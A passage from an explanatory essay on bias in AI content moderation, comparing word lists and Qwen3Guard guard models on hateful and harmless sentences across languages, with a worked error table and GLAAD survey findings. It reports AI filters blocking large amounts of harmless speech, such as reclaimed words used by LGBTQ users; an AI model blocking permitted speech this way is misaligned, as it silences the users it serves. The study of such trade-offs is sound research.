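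The word list provides the clearest evidence for a shared cause. It caught much of the hidden hatred only because the sentences contained words such as "gay" and "black", and the same words caused many of its false alarms. The evidence is less clear for the guard models, which may fall short of native speakers because they rely on surface form or because they don't know the language well enough. The second explanation seems likely for Arabic, where the larger Qwen3Guard hardly improved on the small one. In English, the larger model did much better on both kinds of error, which would be difficult if it only matched words.

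The study also shows the danger of counting only false positives. The Hindi sentences were in the Latin alphabet, as many people write Hindi online, but the word list had Hindi words only in their traditional script. The list flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, so it would appear to treat Hindi speakers perfectly by a measure like the one Proebsting and colleagues used, but it also missed all the hateful ones.

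Sabadin and colleagues tested how existing systems perform, but not their more ambitious claim that a system trained to recognise harmful behaviour would serve different communities more equally. No suitable test sets exist yet for scams, grooming or coercion. Because their company develops such systems, independent researchers should run that test. The existing results also call for some caution, because the sentences are artificial and the guard models weren't built to moderate hate speech. The study covers whole languages and doesn't compare AAE with mainstream English.

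### The case for strict filters

The strongest argument for strict filtering is that the groups it silences often most need its protection. If a developer loosens a threshold so that gay users can call each other "queer", more messages that use the word as an insult will also get through. Dorn and colleagues found that Perspective already missed more than half of the posts that were harmful when an outsider wrote them.

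The word list tested by Sabadin and colleagues shows the size of such a trade-off. They also tested a longer English version that included very common words, such as "people". Adding words to a list, like lowering a classifier's threshold, makes the system flag more of everything. The table applies the measured error rates to 1,000 imaginary messages, 900 harmless and 100 hateful, all as hard to classify as the test sentences.

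| Filter | Harmless messages blocked | Hateful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Longer word list (strict) | 632 | 46 |
| Shorter word list (loose) | 474 | 61 |
| Larger Qwen3Guard | 236 | 9 |

Switching from the strict list to the loose one lets through 158 more harmless messages and 15 more hateful ones. This is worthwhile if letting through one hateful message does less harm than blocking about ten harmless ones. But the balance depends on how much abuse a group receives. If half of the messages were hateful, the loose list would let through about 88 more harmless messages and 75 more hateful ones. A threshold that suits most users may therefore leave a heavily targeted group with too little protection.

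However, the larger Qwen3Guard, in the last row, makes far fewer errors of both kinds than either word list, which weakens the argument for accepting a bad filter. Adjusting a system's threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but developers can reduce both by building or choosing a better system. The Arabic results show that these gains may not reach every group, so developers need to check both error rates for each group separately.

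LGBTQ people seem to want both protection and freedom to speak. *Build for Everyone* (2026), a report by the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, cites a 2025 survey in which 71% of LGBTQ adults in the United States worried about AI bias in moderation and 65% thought AI could help protect them through better moderation tools. GLAAD asks companies to enforce their rules against hate and harassment without suppressing LGBTQ voices, and to keep people involved in the decisions. The report draws mainly on other people's work. It quotes a 2024 article by the journalist Sophia Chen in *Nature Computational Science* for its claim that safety filters have removed a disproportionate amount of LGBTQ content.

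The argument for strict filtering is also weaker for a chatbot than for a social network. On a social network, an insult that the filter misses reaches the person it targets. If a user uses a reclaimed slur when writing to a chatbot about her friends, nobody else sees the message, so blocking it protects no one. The risk is greater when a user asks for text to send to someone else, or when the chatbot might insult the user. Developers could therefore filter what users write about their own lives more loosely than what the chatbot writes for them. This would require a guard model that can distinguish the two, and the results of Chance and Chang suggest that adding a sentence to its policy won't be enough.
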